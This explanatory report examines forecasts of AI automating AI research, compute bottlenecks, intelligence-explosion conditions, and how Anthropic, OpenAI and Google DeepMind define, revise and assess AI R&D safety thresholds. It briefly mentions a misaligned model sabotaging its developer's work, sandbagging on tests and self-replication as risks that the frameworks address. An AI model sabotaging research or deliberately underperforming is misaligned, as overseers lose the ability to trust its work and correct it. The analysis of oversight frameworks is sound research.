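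AI also probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code where a mistake could ruin a large training run. When Kwa allows for this, keeping *β* at 0.5, his estimate falls from 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7. Correcting for wordiness as well lowers it to about 1.8 to 2.1.

The model also errs in the other direction, because it leaves out AI's help with anything except code. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, an uplift of 2 would become 2.4. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. A figure of 1.5 would be hard to rule out, because the result depends so much on *β* and on the value of the extra code.

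### Researchers also need computing power

A researcher with twice as many ideas still needs chips to test them. Forecasters often multiply the two inputs together:

research effort = labour^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*)

If labour and compute have equal weight, *a* is 0.5, and doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. If the two can't replace each other at all and compute is scarcer, the extra labour adds nothing and the factor is 1.

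Greenblatt's version, which both Kwa and Tadepalli use, gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. An uplift of 2.8 then speeds up research by a factor of 1.8, and an uplift of 3.5 doubles its pace. "Labour" here means what Redwood Research calls serial labour acceleration, in which the same people do everything faster.

Cotra ran this calculation backwards. She started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and worked out how much faster the researchers must be working to cause that. Her answer is much higher than 3.5, for two reasons.

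AI models improve through better software and because companies train them with more compute. If the two used to contribute equally, and training compute kept growing at its old pace, software would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this software speedup. She gives labour and experiments equal weight, so she squares those figures to get a labour uplift of four to nine times.

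Her other reason is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy improvements faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift might be around tenfold after several months of this, although she calls the figure very uncertain. She notes that it is close to the 12-fold average in Anthropic's informal staff polls. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because people have previously overestimated how much AI helps them.

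Kwa's figure of 2.5 is for the second quarter of 2026, and Cotra's figure of ten is for October. A fourfold rise in a few months would be startling, even though Anthropic got stronger internal models in between and Kwa counted only help with code. At least one of the two sets of assumptions is probably wrong, and Tadepalli's argument about compute suggests that the error may be in how compute is treated. On Greenblatt's weights, labour alone would have to rise 3.5-fold to double research effort. If Anthropic increased its compute for experiments in step with its researchers' productivity, each would only have to double.

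### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

People disagree about how far labour can replace compute. Better researchers can choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, but some ideas can only be tested in large, expensive training runs.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to measure whether AI companies can use compute in place of people. Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff numbers and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies responded by buying a lot more compute per employee, that suggests they could use it in place of people. If compute per employee rose only a little, companies probably need to increase both together.

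The basic model gives an ease of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that labour and compute can replace each other well. The alternative model measures compute by how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best AI model. Because the best AI models kept growing, each experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. With this measure, the estimate drops to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

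Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The data are also rough, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies. They assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the alternative model, because it implies that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. In effect, they used training compute to explain a third of training compute, so a close fit is to be expected. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

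The basic model has better data but leaves out the growing size of experiments, which is why people worry about compute. If the basic model were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. So the study doesn't settle the question. A company could learn more from its own records by comparing research teams that received extra compute with teams that didn't.

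### When does the loop speed up?

So far, better AI has raised research effort once. In recursive self-improvement, each new model raises it again. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on whether the supply of AI researchers grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

To isolate that race, suppose a company's compute is fixed and AI does all the research. Software efficiency is how much capability the company gets from a given amount of compute. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If compute for experiments isn't a limit, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows down when *r* is below 1.

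Suppose one doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months, and twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work. If *r* is 2, the next three doublings take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If *r* is 0.5, they take 24, 48 and 96 months. AI does all the research in both cases, but only the first leads to an intelligence explosion.

A shortage of compute makes the condition stricter. With equal weights for labour and compute, doubling the number of AI researchers produces only half a doubling of research effort, so *r* has to be above 2. If *r* were exactly 2, every doubling would keep taking 12 months. Whitfill and Wu show that when labour can't replace compute at all, progress explodes only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. They consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

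Nobody has measured *r* reliably. Whitfill and Wu cite research by Erdil and colleagues that found *r* could be above 1, but the evidence was imperfect and varied between areas.

Full automation won't arrive all at once, either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period when people still do some of the work. In the model, better technology increases the amount of AI research each unit of compute provides and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so more of one doesn't make up for less of another. Running more copies of an AI model therefore brings smaller and smaller gains until the model can take over more kinds of task. For example, a company with millions of cheap agents could still be held up by its human researchers if the agents can't choose a good experiment.

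Compute isn't fixed in practice. Kwa says it is tripling every year. Under Greenblatt's weights, that growth alone raises research effort about 1.6-fold a year. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research effort would be 5.1 times as high. Ideas would also have become harder to find by then, but progress could be very fast even if the feedback loop never became self-sustaining.

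### Davidson's reading of the evidence from Anthropic

Davidson used METR's assessment to examine each stage of the loop. His conclusions are tentative, and METR's readers can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted it.

He is most confident that more capable models provide more research labour. He now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index seems to have produced a big rise in useful research work at Anthropic.

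A shortage of compute could limit how much extra labour adds to total research effort. Davidson argues that extra labour has roughly doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress, without compute holding it back. If labour and compute had to rise together, increasing only one of them should have made little difference. He thinks this rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, which some economists hold, but not a bottleneck that appears later, which is the version he always found most plausible. Some improvements may also work only in very large models, so researchers couldn't discover them without more training compute. Mowshowitz takes METR's report to mean that no observed bottleneck would stop further acceleration, but today's records would show little sign of a bottleneck that hasn't appeared yet.

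But if Tadepalli is right that compute for experiments probably grew along with labour, we can infer much less from the doubling about what more labour would do without more compute.

The last link is from research effort back to more capable models. Davidson thinks it is a little stronger than he had believed, because some of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, not from extra effort. He points out that sceptics can't dismiss every link at once, because anyone who doubts that AI sped up Anthropic's research has to explain the faster progress some other way, most naturally by each unit of effort achieving more. That argument holds for the past year, but the loop needs high returns that last, and a new training method can provide a burst of easy gains that soon runs out.

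Davidson considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but thinks it "could go either way". He is much more confident that full automation is closer. Even if the loop never speeds up, he expects automating AI R&D to make progress two to three times as fast, a pace he doesn't think society could handle.

### Forecasts of full automation

The AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes forecasts, defines its milestones by whether a company would choose AI over human workers. With an Automated Coder, a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, it would rather have AI alone do its research than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

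In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead use coding uplift to forecast when the Automated Coder milestone will be reached. Their simplest version assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. On these guesses, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

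If today's uplift were only 1.5, the date would be one doubling time later, in the autumn of 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would bring it forward to late 2027. Lifland and colleagues derived the shorter doubling time from Anthropic's staff surveys. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower. Since the surveys don't form a reliable trend, little data supports either doubling time.

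In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

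They tried several methods, each with its own weak point:

| Method | What has to be true | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgment | Progress keeps its current pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own uplift | Self-reports are accurate and growth stays exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much of its R&D AI does | The ratings keep rising at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
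| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | Each point keeps adding more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | METR's estimate is right and so is the model | February 2027 |

Most of the dates fall within about a year of each other, but the methods share a lot of evidence. Nearly all rely on Anthropic data, and the earliest date depends on METR's judgment that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If AI caused only half of a doubling, the speed-up due to AI would be a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7.

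Another problem with the simulations is that, before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Keeping only the runs that match therefore bases the forecast on a small and unusual set of futures, from a model that had just predicted poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

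### More sceptical forecasts

METR (2025) published forecasts in August 2025 from AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Both groups estimated the chance that effective compute, which combines software efficiency with physical compute, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert estimate was 20% and the median superforecaster estimate was 8%. Both groups thought a big acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, so almost all of the speed-up would have to come from software.

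They then considered a scenario in which AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%. Apparently even AI this capable wouldn't convince most of the experts that progress was about to triple in speed. METR later estimated a twofold acceleration at one company. That doesn't prove the experts wrong, but it came early in the period they were forecasting.

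*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, is sceptical but gives no date. It predicts that agents will speed up narrow work, such as making training more efficient, but that getting better at tasks a computer can check won't lead to broad recursive self-improvement or explosive progress. This assumes that AI companies need open-ended research to keep improving their models. If most progress comes from raising known scores, as Anthropic argues, the prediction could be wrong even if agents remain poor at choosing research questions.

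The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated in October 2026 that there was about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing its alert thresholds for AI research by the end of 2027. In the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model, Google DeepMind reported that the model had not reached the company's critical levels for such work. The forecast predates METR's assessment, and it depends on what Google decides to report as well as on what its models can do. Google could also be behind Anthropic, so the estimate doesn't directly contradict the AI Futures Project's.

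### How earlier forecasts have done

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, that change was a mistake.

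In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was at about 65% of the pace set by the scenario's quantitative predictions, a figure later raised to about 75%. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's newer time horizons were growing faster, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one. In November, the group calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the original scenario.

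The group gives its current dates to the month, but these revisions make them look less precise than that. Publishing numerical forecasts that can turn out wrong is still useful, because readers can see which assumption changed each date. For example, Kokotajlo changed both his reading of the data and his requirement for the Automated Coder, and he could not have learned from any new measurement how long the required time horizon was.

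Forecasts of fast progress have also failed over shorter periods. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen good arguments that the best models might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached about three and a half hours. METR's estimates passed eight hours with Opus 4.6 the following February, so the arguments were off by about six months. Six months is a small error in a forecast for the 2030s but a large one for anyone planning around full automation in 2027.

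## The automation thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research could easily be wrong by a year or more. A safety framework can still work despite that uncertainty because the developer ties its plans to an ability or an event instead of a date.

Three leading developers have detailed thresholds for AI R&D. Their current documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026; version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025; and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), from April 17, 2026. Amazon's framework, one of the twelve covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also has an AI R&D threshold, for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of advanced models.

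### Replacing the researchers

Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. For example, if those employees cost $400 million a year, models that did all their work for $2 billion a year would meet the threshold.

Google DeepMind has a similar "automation" level. Under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, a model reached this level if it could fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" at about the same cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team. Agents that replaced a five-person data-filtering team would meet the definition on the first reading but fall far short on the second.

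OpenAI's highest level, Critical, is for a model that can improve itself recursively by doing all of AI R&D. OpenAI would count a "superhuman research-scientist" agent as one sign of this. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, and that OpenAI gives no criterion for how much broader this agent's abilities would have to be.

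These definitions concern what a model can do, so a company could in principle detect that a model had crossed a threshold before replacing any staff. The most direct test would be to give agents a team's entire workload for several months. Smaller tests can show that a model hasn't crossed the threshold. For example, if the original authors reject the agents' papers, as they did in the shadow evaluations, the agents aren't ready to replace a whole research staff. But passing those tests wouldn't prove that agents were ready, because the job includes choosing a research programme, and it can take years to tell whether the choice was good. The clearest evidence that AI can do the whole job would therefore probably come after AI was already doing most of it.

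### An assistant for every researcher

A model reaches OpenAI's lower level, High, if it helps the company's researchers as much as if each of them had a "highly performant" assistant with the skills of a mid-career research engineer, compared with what they could do in 2024. A model can reach this level without replacing anyone.

Productivity trials, staff surveys and internal records could all provide evidence that a model has crossed the threshold. They only work once people have started using the model, so the evidence comes after the crossing, though perhaps only weeks later. OpenAI can test a model earlier with benchmarks based on its own research tasks, but someone has to decide what score would show that the model helps as much as a mid-career engineer.

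The comparison with 2024 also gets harder every year. Researchers already used chatbots then, and many have since changed what they work on. It would be hard to recreate the 2024 conditions in a new trial, because METR had trouble finding developers who would do even half their tasks without AI.

### Progress at a multiple of its old speed

Anthropic also considers its threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably relate to automation. The current policy has several conditions:

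- Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
- The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
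- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

"Double" here means two years of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. Two such years give 9 × 9, so a year at double speed is equivalent to an 81-fold increase, not an 18-fold one.

Google DeepMind's "acceleration" level has no numerical threshold. In version 3.0 of its framework, the level applied when a model had been used to speed up AI development and AI progress was "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result.

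OpenAI's Critical level has a much higher bar. Either the superhuman agent or a sustained speedup in progress would meet it. The speedup means making an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

Developers can observe a speed-up only after it has happened. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm its fivefold speed-up, it would complete three of these improvements in the meantime, or more than a year's progress at the 2024 pace. More data helps only gradually. Even with about a year of models after the break in the trend, METR's estimate for Anthropic was too uncertain to place the company above or below 2.

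Anthropic's use of the word "expect" partly solves this problem, because the company can act on a forecast. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a record of past models, especially if the developer keeps the forecast secret.

### Alarms below the danger level

A developer that set its only threshold exactly at the point of danger would need perfect tests and safeguards that were already built. But tests have errors, safeguards can take months to build, and models keep improving between rounds of tests.

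Google DeepMind uses early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold below each critical level. A model that reaches the alert threshold needs closer examination, though it may not have reached the critical level.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a safety buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, the buffer lasts about ten months. If the same ninefold growth takes six months, the buffer lasts about five. A buffer defined by effective compute therefore gives a developer the least time when progress is fastest, which is when the developer most needs it.

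Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough for confident predictions of how large it should be. In its current policy, Anthropic says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible triggers for less demanding safeguards, but it doesn't set any for AI R&D.

METR treats Anthropic's threshold as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. These judgments are compatible because a useful early warning comes while the risk is still low. But people may stop taking the warnings seriously after several without visible harm.

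### The same facts under each definition

Suppose AI gives a company's researchers an uplift of 2, and the company's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI. AI hasn't fully automated anyone's job. Each developer's definitions would classify this company differently:

| Threshold | Crossed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | No | People still do part of every job |
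| Anthropic, doubled progress | Not yet, unless the company expects to reach 2 | A year brings a 65-fold increase in effective compute instead of 81-fold |
| OpenAI, High | Probably | An uplift of 2 is about what a very good assistant would provide |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | A 20-week improvement takes 10.5 weeks, not four |
| Google DeepMind, automation | No | AI can't do a whole team's work |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Probably | Most people would call 1.9 times as fast "substantially" faster |

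With an uplift of 2, the company probably reaches OpenAI's High level. The engineer in the opening example would get the same uplift from an assistant who took over all her coding and run-watching. A real assistant would also need some of her time for instructions, so an uplift of 2 is at least as good as having a real assistant. But if the figure includes many Cadillac tasks, the gain in value could be well below 2.

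The result of Anthropic's doubling test depends on the baseline period. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already helping researchers a little. If that help had made progress 10% faster, a further 1.9-fold speed-up would bring the total to 2.09 times the rate without AI. Anthropic might then have crossed the threshold with no change in its latest models.

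### What each developer has declared

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus (the document a company files before selling shares to the public) that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The previous day, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because a company can expect progress to double before any existing model shows it. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Others disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold earlier.

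OpenAI released its latest models on November 17. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Astra's rating is below Critical, the level OpenAI assigned both models for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the tests for High self-improvement but no separate section for Critical self-improvement, although it has sections on Critical abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

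Google DeepMind has not declared that any of its models has reached its critical capability levels (CCLs) for automation or acceleration. Its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on October 13, lists both as "CCL not reached", according to FutureSearch.

These declarations can't be used to rank the three companies, because each company uses a different test. The imaginary company in the table would be at OpenAI's High level but might not yet meet Anthropic's doubling test. Whether it meets Google DeepMind's threshold also depends on how much faster progress must be to count as "substantially" faster.

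### How the definitions have changed since 2023

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, had no AI R&D threshold. The closest equivalent was a test for autonomous replication and adaptation, Anthropic's term for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 Anthropic made this test a checkpoint for further evaluation, saying that the abilities it had described didn't need the stronger safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development.

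In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* split that threshold in two. AI R&D-4 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. AI R&D-5 was the ability to make two years of progress in one, measured at the average 2018–2024 rate. Anthropic estimated that rate at a 35-fold increase in effective compute per year, so the threshold was roughly a 1,000-fold increase in one year.

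In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold, dropping the comparison with an entry-level researcher but keeping the idea of two years' progress in one. In April, it reworded the threshold to rule out researchers' productivity as the measure. In July, it addressed another ambiguity. If a chip shortage would have halved the speed of progress but AI tools doubled it again, progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic decided not to count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. It explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

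OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered AI research under "model autonomy", together with a model's ability to survive and copy itself. A model could reach Critical by doing AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a twofold improvement in computing efficiency. The April 2025 version made self-improvement a separate category. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk and moved self-replication to a list of research topics. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the changes as a sharper focus on the most important risks. A single efficiency discovery would have been much easier to test for than a fivefold speed-up that lasts for months, and probably easier for a model to achieve.

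In May 2024, Google DeepMind's original framework, preserved in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, gave algorithmic progress at three times its previous pace as an example of a significant acceleration. Version 3.0 used the word "substantially" instead of a number. On the assumptions Cotra used for software and compute, making overall progress 1.9 times as fast requires algorithmic progress 2.8 times as fast. The imaginary company would therefore have fallen just short of the original example, but it probably meets the later definition.

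The 2024 framework also described a model that could accelerate research, while version 3.0 described one that had already been used to do so, which means the warning comes later. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions in version 3.0 to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the next update, reports that version 3.1 merged the AI research category with the one for misalignment. The analysis considers the update an improvement overall but finds that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

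### Do the thresholds move when models get close?

The timing of Anthropic's biggest change looks suspicious. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the entry-level researcher threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, it published a policy without that threshold. The closest replacement was far more demanding, since a model would meet it only if AI could substitute for the entire research staff. A threshold does little to constrain a developer that can rewrite it whenever a model gets close.

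Anthropic also changed what it commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current policy has much narrower conditions for delaying development.

Anthropic argues that the early definitions measured danger poorly. It explained the February rewrite by saying that capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. The comparison with an entry-level researcher shows the problem. A model may code better than any new graduate and still be unable to tell when an experiment has gone wrong, so it can be dangerous without fully replacing an entry-level researcher. The main worry behind this threshold was that a misaligned model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic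 now covers that risk with a separate threshold, which depends on how much a company relies on its AI systems, what they can access and whether they could plausibly carry out sabotage. Those conditions are closer to the danger than a comparison with a junior employee.

This defence is convincing for the sabotage risk and for the 2023 test of self-replication. It is weaker for acceleration, because Anthropic had to revise the new threshold twice within five months of the rewrite. "Double the rate of progress" is no easier to measure than the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, which a company can at least test by trying its models on the work.

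Developers have made some thresholds easier to meet and others harder. Google DeepMind's 2024 definition of full automation required AI to run the entire AI R&D process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. By version 3.0, the definition required only that AI automate a team's work at a comparable cost, which is easier to achieve. Anthropic made its own threshold harder to meet in July 2026, then declared in November that it had met the stricter version. A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose such a result.

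Developers could dispel much of the suspicion by applying both the old and new definitions to their current models whenever they change a definition. Readers could then see whether the new wording altered any verdicts. As another remedy, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes that independent evaluators decide when a model crosses a threshold. According to the essay, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), but none for self-improvement.

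## How developers turn the evidence into a risk verdict

Developers judge the likelihood of a catastrophe separately, because it can't be inferred just from a model crossing a threshold. Anthropic plans to publish its judgment in a risk report every three to six months. Developers usually support a verdict of low risk by arguing either that the model can't do the dangerous work (an argument from incapability) or that it might be able to, but safeguards would prevent the harm.

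Anthropic moved from the first argument to the second for biological weapons in 2025. In a two-day trial, people planned how someone might acquire such a weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, about two and a half times the 25% scored by people with only the internet. This was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times, but the company no longer felt comfortable ruling out the danger. It added stronger protection against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous answers. These details come from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026).

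Safeguards are harder to rely on when the risk is automated AI research. A filter can block a stranger's question about viruses, but an AI company wants its models to do as much of the company's research as possible. In February, the only measures Anthropic listed against automated R&D were monitoring its models' research ability and checking them for dangerous goals. These measures could reveal a problem but would not slow the research down. Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 therefore depended almost entirely on the model being unable to do the research.

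### Running out of tests that the model fails

An argument from incapability is strongest when the model clearly fails a test that a dangerous model would pass. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could do the dangerous work, and that a capable model would pass the test 95% of the time. If incapable models always fail, a failure lowers the developer's estimate to about 0.6%. But if the test has become so easy that 90% of incapable models also pass, a pass raises the estimate only to 10.5%.

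By February, Anthropic had few useful failures left:

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from a public coding benchmark | Solved 21 of 45 on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | 0.613, above the 0.6 limit for ruling out parity with an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | No one thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, by Anthropic's count |
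| Pace of improvement across Anthropic's models | Roughly steady for about a year, with low confidence |

Once Opus 4.6 passed the 0.6 limit, Anthropic could no longer use the test to show that the model fell short of a junior researcher. But the limit was the test designer's own judgment, so passing it didn't prove that the model had reached that level. According to the model's system card, quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), most of the automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the level of autonomy in question. The coding result is weak evidence too, since a model can fail half of a set of hard problems and still speed up research a lot.

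In February, the pace of improvement looked steady, which was reassuring. But METR later dated the start of Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, and too few models had come out between then and February to show a change.

The survey was the only remaining evidence. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was not "at (or very close to)" the point of fully automating R&D, and rated the risk of catastrophe very low.

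### What was wrong with the survey

Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and control program. They said it couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself, didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities, and had trouble revising a plan when new information came in. These complaints are arguably better evidence than the tally of yes and no answers, because a later test could check each one.

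In its May 2026 review, METR graded the problems it found in Anthropic's argument on a scale from minor to significant to critical. It rated several as significant and none as critical.

One problem was that the lowest answer option was "<50%", so sixteen people who each put the chance of replacement at 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 0.1%. Only the second group's estimates would support a verdict of "very low". METR suggested adding an option below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

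Five of the 16 first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, and METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, so the process could only lower the number of such answers. It would have missed anyone who said "unlikely" because they imagined too demanding a threshold.

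One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model fell short, telling METR that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR thought Anthropic should have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one hadn't answered. In its original review, METR called this a significant problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence. It dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. The missing answer matters because the survey had only 16 respondents, and this person was one of the five whose first answers were the most worrying.

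The wording may also have encouraged low estimates. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling in or out ASL-4, a level that would require stricter safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor problem.

METR also considered the sample size a minor problem, reasonably. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, as many as 17% of the whole staff could still disagree. Asking 160 people would narrow that range, but the answer would still cover everything from 0% to 50%. METR also doubted that staff could judge how much better the model might do with improved tools, especially if they hadn't used it for long. Its own 2025 trial had shown how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their work.

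### A large speed-up without full automation

Anthropic's survey asked whether the model could replace researchers, but the danger could come from speeding them up, so even perfect answers wouldn't have justified the verdict. Suppose choosing the research direction takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI does everything else almost instantly. By Amdahl's law, they could work nearly 10 times as fast, yet every employee could still truthfully answer that the model can't replace a researcher. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that a lack of full automation was enough to call the risk low.

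METR nevertheless agreed with the verdict, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared records of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes. METR found this material useful but not sufficient, and including it would have made the published case stronger.

Evidence from public use arrives late, though. METR began its review on March 6, a month after the model came out, and excluded Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic had finished by the time the review appeared. A developer deciding whether to start using a model can't wait for months of public experience, and won't get any if it never releases the model.

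### The August verdict and an unreleased model

Anthropic's next report included such a model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plan to release "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than its best public model. The August report covers models up to July 15, and in it Anthropic again judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D to be low.

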